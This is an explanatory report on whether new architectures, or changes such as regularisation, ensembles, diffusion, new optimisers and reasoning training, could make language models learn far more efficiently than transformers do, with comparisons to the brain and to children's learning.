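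A better test would cover a wider range of compute. Adding one more ordinary transformer at the scale of the 7.4-billion-parameter model would not be enough. At that scale, the steeper slope predicts a multiplier of 1.8 and a constant gain from 10²⁰ FLOP predicts 1.6, but these differ by only about 1% in reducible loss. At 10²³ FLOP, the predicted multipliers are about 2.2 and 1.6, and the gap in reducible loss grows to 3%. That gap should be measurable with good enough tuning, since Chen and colleagues saw loss change by only 0.0003 between two similar small runs.

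Researchers would need to train both designs on the same text, retune the learning rate and batch size at several scales, repeat some runs, and publish their predictions before the largest runs. Training an ordinary transformer with 10²³ FLOP would take about 1.5% of the compute used for Apertus 70B, so a large laboratory could run the experiment. If the multiplier stopped growing, the result would fit Liu and Gore's theory, with the change improving only the coefficients. If it kept growing at the predicted rate, their claim that the exponents are fixed would be wrong for at least this change.

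## Why do some researchers think present networks are far from efficient?

Children learn language from roughly a hundred-thousandth as many words as a current language model, so a much better way to learn must be possible. It's less clear that the brain learns with less compute, or that matching it would require a new architecture. When researchers have tried to make models learn more from a small amount of text, most of the gains have come from training ordinary transformers differently.

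### Altman's bet and Marcus's reply

Altman's bet on a new architecture circulated widely in March 2026, but it seems to date from 14 February, when Altman spoke at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford University. Asked which area of AI was now as underrated as OpenAI had been in 2016, Altman suggested looking for an architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM, and added that AI models could now help with the search.

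In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as an admission of defeat. He had argued since 2022 that larger language models alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Fourteen months before Marcus's post, Altman had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus pointed out that Altman was now hoping for a breakthrough that nobody had yet made.

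Altman's remark is a bet that a large gain exists, which is a weaker claim than the one Marcus attributes to him. Altman didn't say that AGI depends on a new architecture. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told the same audience that current second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. Someone can consistently believe that transformers will get there and that another design would be far more efficient.

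### The comparison with the brain

The main reason to expect a large gain in efficiency is that people learn from so little data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The gap is even wider for some recent models. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) counts about 13 tokens for every 10 words, so 100 million words is about 130 million tokens. Apertus 70B trained on about 115,000 times that number, and Qwen3-8B on about 280,000 times. For a child who has heard only 10 million words, the ratios are ten times larger.

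The brain also uses little power, roughly 20 watts according to the trade publication Verdict. Its computing rate is much less certain, because nobody knows which biological processes to count or how much arithmetic each is equivalent to. A common round figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ operations. If the true rate were 100 times lower or higher, the total would be 10²² or 10²⁶.

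| | A person | Apertus 70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Up to 130 million tokens | 15 trillion tokens | At least 115,000 |
| Energy over 32 years, or for training | 5.6 MWh | About 5 GWh | About 900 |
| Compute over 32 years, or for training | 10²² to 10²⁶ operations | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.07 to 670 |

Only the gap in data is clearly enormous. The brain may have used either more or less compute than Apertus. Much of the energy gap could come from hardware. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain would perform about 130 times as many operations per joule as the computers that trained Apertus, and a new architecture alone wouldn't change that.

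On the same assumption, over ten years a child's brain performs more than 5,000 times as many operations per token heard as Apertus performed per training token. Much of that activity has nothing to do with language, but the comparison suggests that people may learn from little text partly because they have so much compute available for each token.

### How much of the gap survives?

Evolution may have given people much of what a language model has to learn from text. According to CTech, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, replies that people also learn programming and mathematics more efficiently than models do, though they did not evolve to do either. This is a good answer if evolution supplied specific knowledge, but evolution could instead have supplied a good general method of learning. In that case the gap in learning efficiency would remain, and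 the brain's inherited structure would be an example of the kind of design Altman hopes to find.

Children also see, hear and touch things, and people respond to what they say. If this input explains much of the gap, adding some of it should help models learn. BabyLM, an annual contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, has tried this. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only image-and-text entry scored below the organisers' baseline models, which no entry had beaten the year before either. Models that learned from another model's feedback generally did worse than those that learned only from text. The image result is weak evidence, because the image data the organisers provided may have limited the models' performance. The senses could still account for a large part of the gap, but nobody has measured how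 much.

The comparison should also account for knowledge. Apertus learned far more languages and facts than anyone could, so a fairer comparison would test only what a child can do. For grammar, the gap then almost disappears. Some BabyLM models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Gülbahar and colleagues also found that grammar scores soon levelled off as models grew, while scores on a test about the properties of things kept rising. They suggest the second test depends more on memorised facts.

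Other skills still need more text. The BabyLM models scored below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In a separate study that Charpentier and colleagues cite, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation. The contest's organisers also found that such models could not reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. Earlier work had found that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 times a child's 130 million, which is a large gap but much smaller than 115,000 times.

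The energy comparison changes most. Apertus 70B would need about 0.4 joules to generate a token if it ran as efficiently as it did in training. If generating text is ten times less efficient than training, because processors have to wait for memory, a thousand words would take about 5,000 joules. The brain of a person who spent an hour writing them would use 72,000. A model that first produced 15 times as many tokens of reasoning would lose this advantage. Many people can also share one trained model. Divided among a thousand users, the training energy per user is less than one brain uses in 32 years.

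### What has helped models learn from little text?

Charpentier and colleagues conclude that new architectures and new training objectives produced the best BabyLM entries in 2025. A training objective is the task a model is trained to do, such as predicting the next word or filling in hidden words. The scores on language tasks suggest that objectives mattered at least as much as architecture.

| Model | Main difference from GPT-2 | 10 million words | 100 million words |
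|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | Mixed objectives and a modified transformer | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | Hides the words it finds hard to predict | 58.3 | – |
| Simple Diffusion | Restores text with many words hidden | – | 58.4 |

AMLM-Hard-Decay and Simple Diffusion won the 2025 prizes for language tasks at the two sizes, and both mainly changed the objective. GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, served as a baseline and still had the highest score at 100 million words. It changed both the architecture and the objective, and GPT-2 had only basic training, so GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 can't be attributed to either change. One architectural entry, a mixture of experts, won the separate prize for human-like behaviour at 10 million words.

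BabyLM limits how many times a model can read its text. If children make up for scarce data with abundant compute, a better test is to fix the text and lift the limit on compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 million tokens in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They expect developers to face the same situation, citing estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while training compute grows fourfold.

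With standard settings, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it memorised too much. Kim and colleagues fixed this with regularisation, which means discouraging memorisation, and in particular with weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual for the largest models. Loss then fell steadily with size:

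L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A 300-million-parameter model has a loss of about 3.60 by this formula, and no model trained this way could get below 3.43, however large it was.

Kim and colleagues beat 3.43 with an ensemble of only three 300-million-parameter models, which they trained separately and whose predictions they averaged. With better settings, the projected limit for a very large ensemble was 3.27. One explanation is that text often contains several clues to the same answer, and a single model tends to learn one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. The best combination of regularisation, larger models and ensembles needed an estimated 5.17 times less text than the standard method. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit, so the finished model need not take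 much compute to run. All the models were standard transformers.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reached a 12.9-fold saving in data with a 1.8-billion-parameter transformer and 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps and saved a copy of the model at each low point. Each new copy learned from the text and from the previous copy's predictions, and a final step set how much each copy counted in the ensemble. An ordinary ensemble of well-regularised models had already saved about 10-fold, so most of the gain came from established methods. The best result took 960 passes over the text, which required about 70 times as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size in one pass over 12.9 times as much text.

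Some apparent advantages of new methods disappear once the ordinary model is properly regularised. Diffusion language models, which learn by restoring hidden words, had seemed better than ordinary models at learning from repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* at 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two were about equal. Hiding words during training still improved a well-regularised ordinary model, but only by about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text would.

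The evidence that changing the architecture helps is more modest. Gülbahar and colleagues' best looped transformer trained on 10 million words averaged 46.2 on three tests, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. With 100 million words, a looped model with 404 million parameters beat a standard one with 1.2 billion, but used much more compute. Chen and colleagues also found a benefit from looping, with a 2.2-fold compute saving on repeated text. Gülbahar and colleagues present looping as an alternative to very strong weight decay and ensembles, so its benefits may overlap with those of the other two methods.

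So far, regularisation and ensembles have contributed much more than architecture, but they have closed only a small part of the gap between models and children. If the 12.9-fold saving carried over to a model like Apertus, the model would still need about 9,000 times as much text as a child hears.

### Do researchers think a new architecture is needed?

Ilya Sutskever thinks AI needs a new way of learning, which may or may not involve a new architecture. In November 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, he suggests that people generalize better because their emotions tell them early on whether they are doing well. If so, current models lack a training signal that a transformer might be able to use.

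Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to language models themselves. An article on the news site Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, quotes him as saying that the field will not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Marcus also counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who no longer believe in pure scaling, but quotes nothing from Hassabis to support this. A researcher can also doubt that scale is enough without expecting something to replace the transformer.

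Byrnes goes further than any of them in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expecting a successor to language models that would not rely on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to reach AGI. Byrnes leans towards the view that researchers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency for any given approach, so large gains require a different one. Byrnes accepts that the history of language models is weak evidence for this, and there is no working example of the predicted successor. The brain comparison supports the prediction about compute only if the brain's computing rate is near the bottom of the range of estimates.

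On the other side, Altman argues that sceptics have been wrong about scaling before. When OpenAI began, many researchers thought AGI was a century away and that existing methods would soon stop improving. At a later Stanford event, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. His main evidence was that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture that people had long failed to resolve, which shows that language models can discover new things. He also accepted that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement.

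A more general argument for keeping the transformer is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods which can use more computation usually beat attempts to copy human thinking. The article in Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and describes the case against scaling as largely a hunch. Inefficient learning also matters less for software than for a child, because developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. These points support the claim that transformers can keep improving, but they don't rule out a design that would improve faster.

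In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei says that leading companies regularly find changes that save compute, including adjustments to the basic transformer. He puts many of these savings at about 1.2-fold, some at 2-fold and a few at 10-fold. If the gains multiplied fully, 32 changes of 1.2-fold each would save about 340-fold, close to the transformer's estimated 352-fold saving over the LSTM at 2023 scale. But in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, small refinements together saved much less than their separate gains implied.

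## What have designs that depart from the transformer shown so far?

Reported savings from several recent designs range from 11 to 475 times over ordinary language models. Most of these savings are in running a model, and several come with lower quality or apply only to puzzles. The best controlled evidence of a saving in training compute comes from HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion parameters, but much of its reported gain comes from its training method. The meaning of each result depends on the baseline, the size of the models, whether quality was equal, and whether the ability is general or limited to one kind of task.

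### BDH-CQ: reasoning without words

Most reasoning models work through a problem by writing text, and every token they write takes up memory. BDH-CQ, which the company Pathway introduced in August 2026, reasons in lists of numbers and outputs only the answer. Its main test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

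Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe two stages. The model first reads the example pairs D₁, D₂ and so on, and updates a memory S after each:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

It then turns the new grid into a workspace H, a large set of numbers, and revises it repeatedly using the finished memory:

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

The parameters stay fixed throughout, and after a set number of rounds, a final step converts H into the answer. Extra rounds take more arithmetic but no more memory. H can hold several partial ideas at once. Pathway keeps the exact form of U and F secret.

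Pathway's BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters, solved 118 of 400 public puzzles (29.5%) from ARC Prize's benchmark within two attempts. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on one GPU, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at a low reasoning setting, scored 34.2% and cost 57 times as much per puzzle. That ratio is a poor measure of efficiency because it compares Pathway's hardware cost with a price that OpenAI sets. It fell to about 11 after OpenAI cut its price by 80% on 30 July, although neither model had changed. BDH-CQ's score is also on public puzzles, whereas ARC Prize normally ranks models on private ones.

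The two models also have very different abilities. Luna is a general language model, whereas Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles from the official training set, four public collections of similar puzzles and some private examples. Pathway left out the evaluation puzzles, so the model has to infer each new rule from the examples given with the puzzle. However, the paper also reports a score of about 60% on ConceptARC, which is one of the four collections, so that score may partly reflect familiarity with that collection.

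A fair baseline would be a small transformer trained on the same puzzles. The blogger mvakde describes a test close to this in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, in which an ordinary transformer with 28 million parameters scored 27.5% on the public set after about $2 of training. The two costs aren't comparable, because Pathway's is for running the model, but the similar scores suggest that a model can reach this level without a new architecture.

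The score seems reliable. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, says he replicated it, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. The paper reporting the score also describes an audit as independent, but that audit is weaker evidence because some of the paper's co-authors carried it out.

Tests by Engdahl and colleagues also show that the ability can break down quickly. After examples of sorting two to four bars by height, the model sorted five bars almost without error, but it got only 8 of 24 answers right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate test, adding one example with eight bars raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24.

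### Small recursive models and their puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, also reasons by revising lists of numbers. According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), it has about 27 million parameters in two modules of four transformer layers each. The fast module updates its list, z_L, at every step. The slow module updates its own list, z_H, only once every few steps, as *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) sets out:

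new z_H = F_H(z_H + z_L)

The slow module is meant to hold a plan while the fast one works out the details. HRM keeps the transformer's layers but changes how often and in what order they run.

HRM's developers reported about 40% on ARC-AGI-1. The later Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) reached 45% with 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a list of working notes. According to ARC Prize, a single small network revises the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

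The two-speed structure doesn't seem to explain HRM's results. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four, and this version performed about as well. The paper also cites ARC Prize's finding that an ordinary transformer does about as well as HRM.

These scores also depend on training for the particular test. Engdahl and colleagues point out that such models learn the evaluation puzzles during training, using a label for each puzzle, and can't pick up a new rule just by seeing examples. An even smaller system, CompressARC, reached 20% with 76,000 parameters by spending about 20 minutes on each puzzle. So a tiny model can score well on ARC without learning efficiently in general. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) notes that the original HRM could not generate open-ended text.

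### HRM-Text: a language model for about $1,500

HRM-Text applies the two-speed loop to language. For each token, the fast module runs three times and the slow one once, and the model then repeats this cycle, for a total of eight module runs. Each module holds half of the core parameters, so a token takes about four times as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model of the same size. Training saves some arithmetic by sending corrections back through only the last two runs at first, and later the last five.

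In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model in 46 hours on 16 GPUs, for $1,472. It read 60 billion tokens, including repeats, and used about 10²¹ FLOP. It scored 60.7 on MMLU and 84.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 58.0 and 77.7 with an estimated 162 times as much compute. The open models in the comparison used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much compute as the HRM-Text model.

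Most of that difference can't come from the loop. HRM-Text trained only on questions and answers, with the loss applied only to the answers. Unlike an ordinary language model, it could also read each question in both directions. A controlled experiment added these changes one at a time, using the same question-answer data and equal training compute.

| Model, 1 billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
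|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| With loss on answers only | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| And reading questions in both directions | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM-Text, with both changes | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

When the changes were added in this order, the architecture accounted for between a quarter and two-fifths of the total improvement on these tests. Its contribution depends on the order, however. Without the other two changes, the loop added 17.8 points on GSM8K but only 3.1 on MMLU. The loop's lead on MMLU also shrinks from 7.6 points to 4.1 against a better baseline, a transformer with 3 billion parameters that was trained with about the same compute and scored 56.7.

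The experiment doesn't test the effect of the training data, which is probably also large. The data was mostly exercises and instructions, which resemble the benchmarks far more than ordinary web pages do. Other AI models generated part of it, and the $1,472 doesn't include the cost of training or running them. The developers checked for leaked test questions and found a possible effect on only one benchmark, so leaks are unlikely to explain the scores. Training on similar tasks could still explain much of the lead over general models. Chen and colleagues, who study looped transformers in standard training, say that the unusual set-up makes the contribution of looping hard to isolate.

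HRM-Text is still the strongest evidence here that changing the architecture can improve training, because it beat transformers at equal compute on a range of language tasks. But no larger version exists, so we don't know whether the gain would hold at a larger scale. A TRM-style version, which uses one set of parameters for both modules, became unstable at 1 billion parameters.

### PHOTON: processing text in larger units

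Fujitsu's PHOTON generates text more efficiently by tracking it in units larger than a token. It combines every four tokens into one list of numbers, then every four of those lists into another, so each top-level unit represents 16 tokens. Transformers at both levels track the text so far. Small decoders turn the units back into tokens, and each attends only to its own group and a short summary of the earlier text. The model stores far fewer keys and values, and several decoders can work at once. Fujitsu's *A Hierarchical Architecture Achieves Up to 475× Higher Output Tokens per GPU* (2026) describes the units as meaningful groups of text, but the models that produced the 475× figure used fixed groups of four.

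*PHOTON* (Ichikawa, Takagi and colleagues, 2025) compares its design with ordinary transformers and with the Block Transformer, an earlier design with one level of grouping. The models had similar parameter counts and equal training compute. The figures below are for generating 2,048 tokens after a short prompt. Perplexity measures error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Model | Thousand tokens per second | Cache per text (GiB) | Perplexity |
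|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 600 million | 1.69 | 0.230 | 22.4 |
| Transformer, 1.2 billion | 1.00 | 0.390 | 19.7 |
| Block Transformer, 1.2 billion | 27.55 | 0.051 | 22.8 |
| PHOTON, 1.2 billion | 43.80 | 0.036 | 23.8 |

The figure of 475 is throughput divided by cache memory. PHOTON generated text 44 times faster than the transformer of the same size and used 10.8 times less cache, and 44 × 10.8 is about 475. Fujitsu calls this throughput per GPU, but a GPU must also hold the model's parameters, which take as much memory as before. If the speed test already ran as many texts at once as memory allowed, the calculation also counts part of the memory saving twice.

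PHOTON's perplexity was worse than that of a transformer half its size, and it scored 69.3 on a science test where the full-sized transformer scored 81.5. PHOTON was still 26 times faster than the smaller transformer. But the Block Transformer already had most of that speed advantage. It was only 1.6 times slower than PHOTON, and its perplexity was slightly better. Oddly, a 900-million-parameter transformer ran faster than the 600-million-parameter one, so the shape of the models or the test set-up must have affected the results a good deal.

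Fujitsu found that combining nine of PHOTON's answers, by a vote or by picking the best, was enough to match a transformer's quality. Generating nine answers would reduce a 44-fold speed advantage to about 5-fold, and the method suits only tasks where a program can compare the answers. PHOTON also doesn't save training compute, because it predicted text less well than the transformer when trained with the same budget.

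### How diffusion models generate many tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a block of hidden tokens and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions with a high enough probability and repeats the process for the rest. One pass is rarely enough, because the model predicts each token independently of the others. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", independent predictions might produce "New Angeles". Most large diffusion models now finish one block before starting the next, which lets them reuse the stored keys and values of earlier text.

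A diffusion model is faster because it uses each fetch of its parameters from memory to work on a whole block of tokens, while an ordinary model has to fetch its parameters for each token. The advantage is smaller on a busy server, where an ordinary model can already use one fetch for many users.

Reda, Kamalu and colleagues (2026) give the best comparison of speed and quality in *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower*. They made two copies of a trained Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, kept one fixed to read the finished text, and trained the other to fill in blocks of 16 tokens. The resulting model generated text 2.42 times faster than the original and kept 98.7% of its benchmark performance, with small losses in code and mathematics. However, it needs memory for both copies.

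Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, generates up to 256 tokens at once. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that it produces 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for a Gemma 4 model of the same size, but scores lower on all six quality tests. According to *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model had four times the throughput of Qwen3-8B at comparable accuracy, though the two models were trained differently. The start-up Inception also reports 1,107 tokens per second for its commercial model Mercury 2.5, and its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* compares the model's quality with that of small commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

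### What diffusion costs in training

Diffusion models need more training compute than ordinary ones, 16 times as much according to a widely cited 2025 study by Shen Nie and colleagues. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models, nearly all with budgets of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, to check that figure.

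| Change, each added to the one before | Training compute relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Older design and older measure of loss | 17.8 |
| Loss measured in the order the model fills in tokens | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Separate networks for finished and hidden text | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

The older measure scored the model on filling in tokens in random order, which it never does in practice. Smaller blocks make diffusion more like ordinary generation, so they reduce the extra training compute but also the number of tokens the model can produce at once. The team tested two designs at three times the budget, and the gap in loss held. All the models used the same learning rate and batch size, so tuning each model separately could change the ratios.

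Developers can avoid most of the extra compute by converting an ordinary model, as they can with sparse attention and recurrent layers. Reda and colleagues trained their second copy on about 2.1 trillion tokens, compared with 25 trillion for the original model. This adds roughly a tenth to the original training compute, estimated using the 6ND rule with an allowance for running the fixed copy.

Training from scratch can also produce a competitive model. iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 12 trillion tokens, averaged 63.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. After fine-tuning, it trailed Qwen, 67.1 to 77.1. Its developers attribute the gap to reinforcement learning, a further training stage that only the Qwen model had.

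Diffusion models seemed to have one training advantage, which was that they learned more from scarce text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that they could train on the same text up to 100 times and learn almost as much as from new text, compared with about four times for ordinary models. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) estimated that diffusion models used scarce data more than three times as efficiently as ordinary models, though ordinary models did better when text was plentiful. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the benefit to hiding tokens at random during training. Ordinary models matched or beat diffusion models when they had similar safeguards against memorisation, as Xu and colleagues also found.

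### JEPA and nested learning

Yann LeCun's preferred alternative to language models is JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. It hides part of an image or video and trains a network to predict a numerical summary of the missing part instead of the exact pixels, so the network can ignore unpredictable details. In 2023, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta reported that a JEPA image model needed less than a tenth as much processor time to train as a pixel-predicting model of the same size. Both were transformers, so the reduction came from the training objective.

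Google built a test model called Hope using nested learning, which treats architecture and optimiser as one system. Different parts of Hope update at different rates, and some keep learning while the model processes text. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did better on language tests than a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text, though the two may have used different amounts of compute.

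### Training compute, running cost and scale

| Design | Baseline | Size | Quality | Tasks | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | Commercial language model | 150 million | Slightly lower | ARC puzzles | Running cost |
| HRM and TRM | Plain transformer, for HRM | 7–27 million | About equal | Puzzles | Parameters |
| HRM-Text | Transformers with equal compute | 1 billion | Higher | Language | Training compute |
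| PHOTON | Transformer of equal size | 1.2 billion | Lower | Language | Running cost |
| TwoTower (diffusion) | The model it came from | 30 billion | Slightly lower | Language | Running time |

Only HRM-Text saves training compute, has general language ability, and was compared with a transformer trained with equal compute. Its training run was about 6,700 times smaller than Apertus 70B's.

Diffusion models have come closest to frontier scale. By the 6ND rule, training iLLaDA took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Apertus 70B took and about a seventeenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP typical of a large modern run. A 2025 paper cited by Wang, He and colleagues describes a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. Inception believes that its Mercury 2.5 is the largest diffusion model ever trained.

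Pathway plans to build a language model on BDH-CQ's architecture and says that early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters follow "Transformer-like scaling laws". If that means the same slope as the transformer's, the design could still save compute by a constant factor, but its advantage in training would not grow with scale the way the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have.

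## Can large gains come without a new architecture?

Large gains have already come without a new architecture, at least on tests of mathematics and science. Training models to reason at length raised scores on such tests as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, according to Epoch AI. But no single change outside architecture has come near the 352-fold saving that transformers may have brought over LSTMs, and some alternatives to a new architecture are close to limits that are easy to calculate.

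Gundlach and colleagues describe past progress as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design, and they suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. In their tally up to 2023, the switch to the transformer outweighs everything else, and the later refinements add little. Their case is stronger if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, because a constant gain from another source would eventually be smaller.

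The main reply is that this history leaves out too much, since it stops in 2023 and excludes reasoning training, and the team ran no experiments on data. In the comparison of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, newer data saved about three times as much compute as newer model recipes. Changes other than architecture can also bring gains that grow with scale, as the Chinchilla correction did. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of training curves. Gundlach and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 finding that discarding the right training examples can make loss fall exponentially instead of following the usual power law.

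### Better optimisers

AdamW, the standard optimiser, scales each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, as *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) explains. (A gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to a parameter.) Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts a whole table of parameters together. Mathematically, any table of corrections is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength, and a few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so that the weak patterns also affect what the model learns. It first shrinks the table until no strength s exceeds 1, then applies this formula five times, with coefficients listed in *Muon* (2025):

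new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.2.

AdamW seems to need about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady gain of that size in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain depended on tuning, and it fell below 1.1 times in the largest model when the settings were adjusted using a rule that works well for AdamW. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports gains of 1.55 times for Muon and 2.01 times for a modified version. All three optimisers had nearly the same scaling exponent, so the better ones lowered the scaling curve without making it much steeper.

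It's less certain that the gain lasts in larger models. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites one study that found a gain of up to 2-fold for Muon and another in which the data savings from newer optimisers shrank as models grew. A formula in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) predicts that at 7 billion parameters Muon will have a slightly higher loss than AdamW, 2.573 against 2.571. That difference is smaller than the typical error of the fits, but a 1.4-fold saving would correspond to a gap of about 0.03 in Muon's favour, so the formula still implies that Muon would lose nearly all of its advantage. One reason to doubt this prediction is that the fits give the two optimisers different loss floors, 1.81 for Muon and 1.73 for AdamW, although the floor should depend only on the text.

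Muon also takes longer than AdamW to compute each update. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when the researchers compared them by training time. Muon's updates took up more than half of that time. The models were small and ran on a single processor. An optimiser updates the parameters once per training step, however much text the step covers, so the updates should take a smaller share of the time in large runs with big batches.

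### Training models to reason at length

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Developers make such a model by further training a language model on worked solutions. They then let it attempt many problems and reinforce the chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg expressed this gain as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then calculated how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less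 than 20% more compute to train than the models they were built on.

About half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from extra computation each time someone uses the model, and the rest comes from training. If the total is 10-fold, each contributed about 3-fold. Ho and Berg could separate the two because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with or without extended thinking. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer.

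Whether reasoning saves compute overall therefore depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a reasoning model takes 20% more compute to train than an ordinary one and writes 15 times as many tokens. The alternative is an ordinary model trained with ten times the compute, which would be about three times as large. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated token, the reasoning model needs less total compute only until its answers, not counting the reasoning, reach about 2.2 times the length of the original training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Apertus 70B, that is about 33 trillion tokens of answers, or only 33,000 for each of a billion users. Reasoning is an efficient way to reach a new level of ability, but it can use more compute overall once the model is offered to the public.

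The gain also varies by task. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. The largest gains were in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Ho and Berg think reasoning was plausibly a bigger improvement than the transformer, at least on their benchmarks. That is reasonable if the transformer reduced the compute needed by about 10-fold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, but not if it reduced it by 352-fold.

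### Distillation and synthetic data

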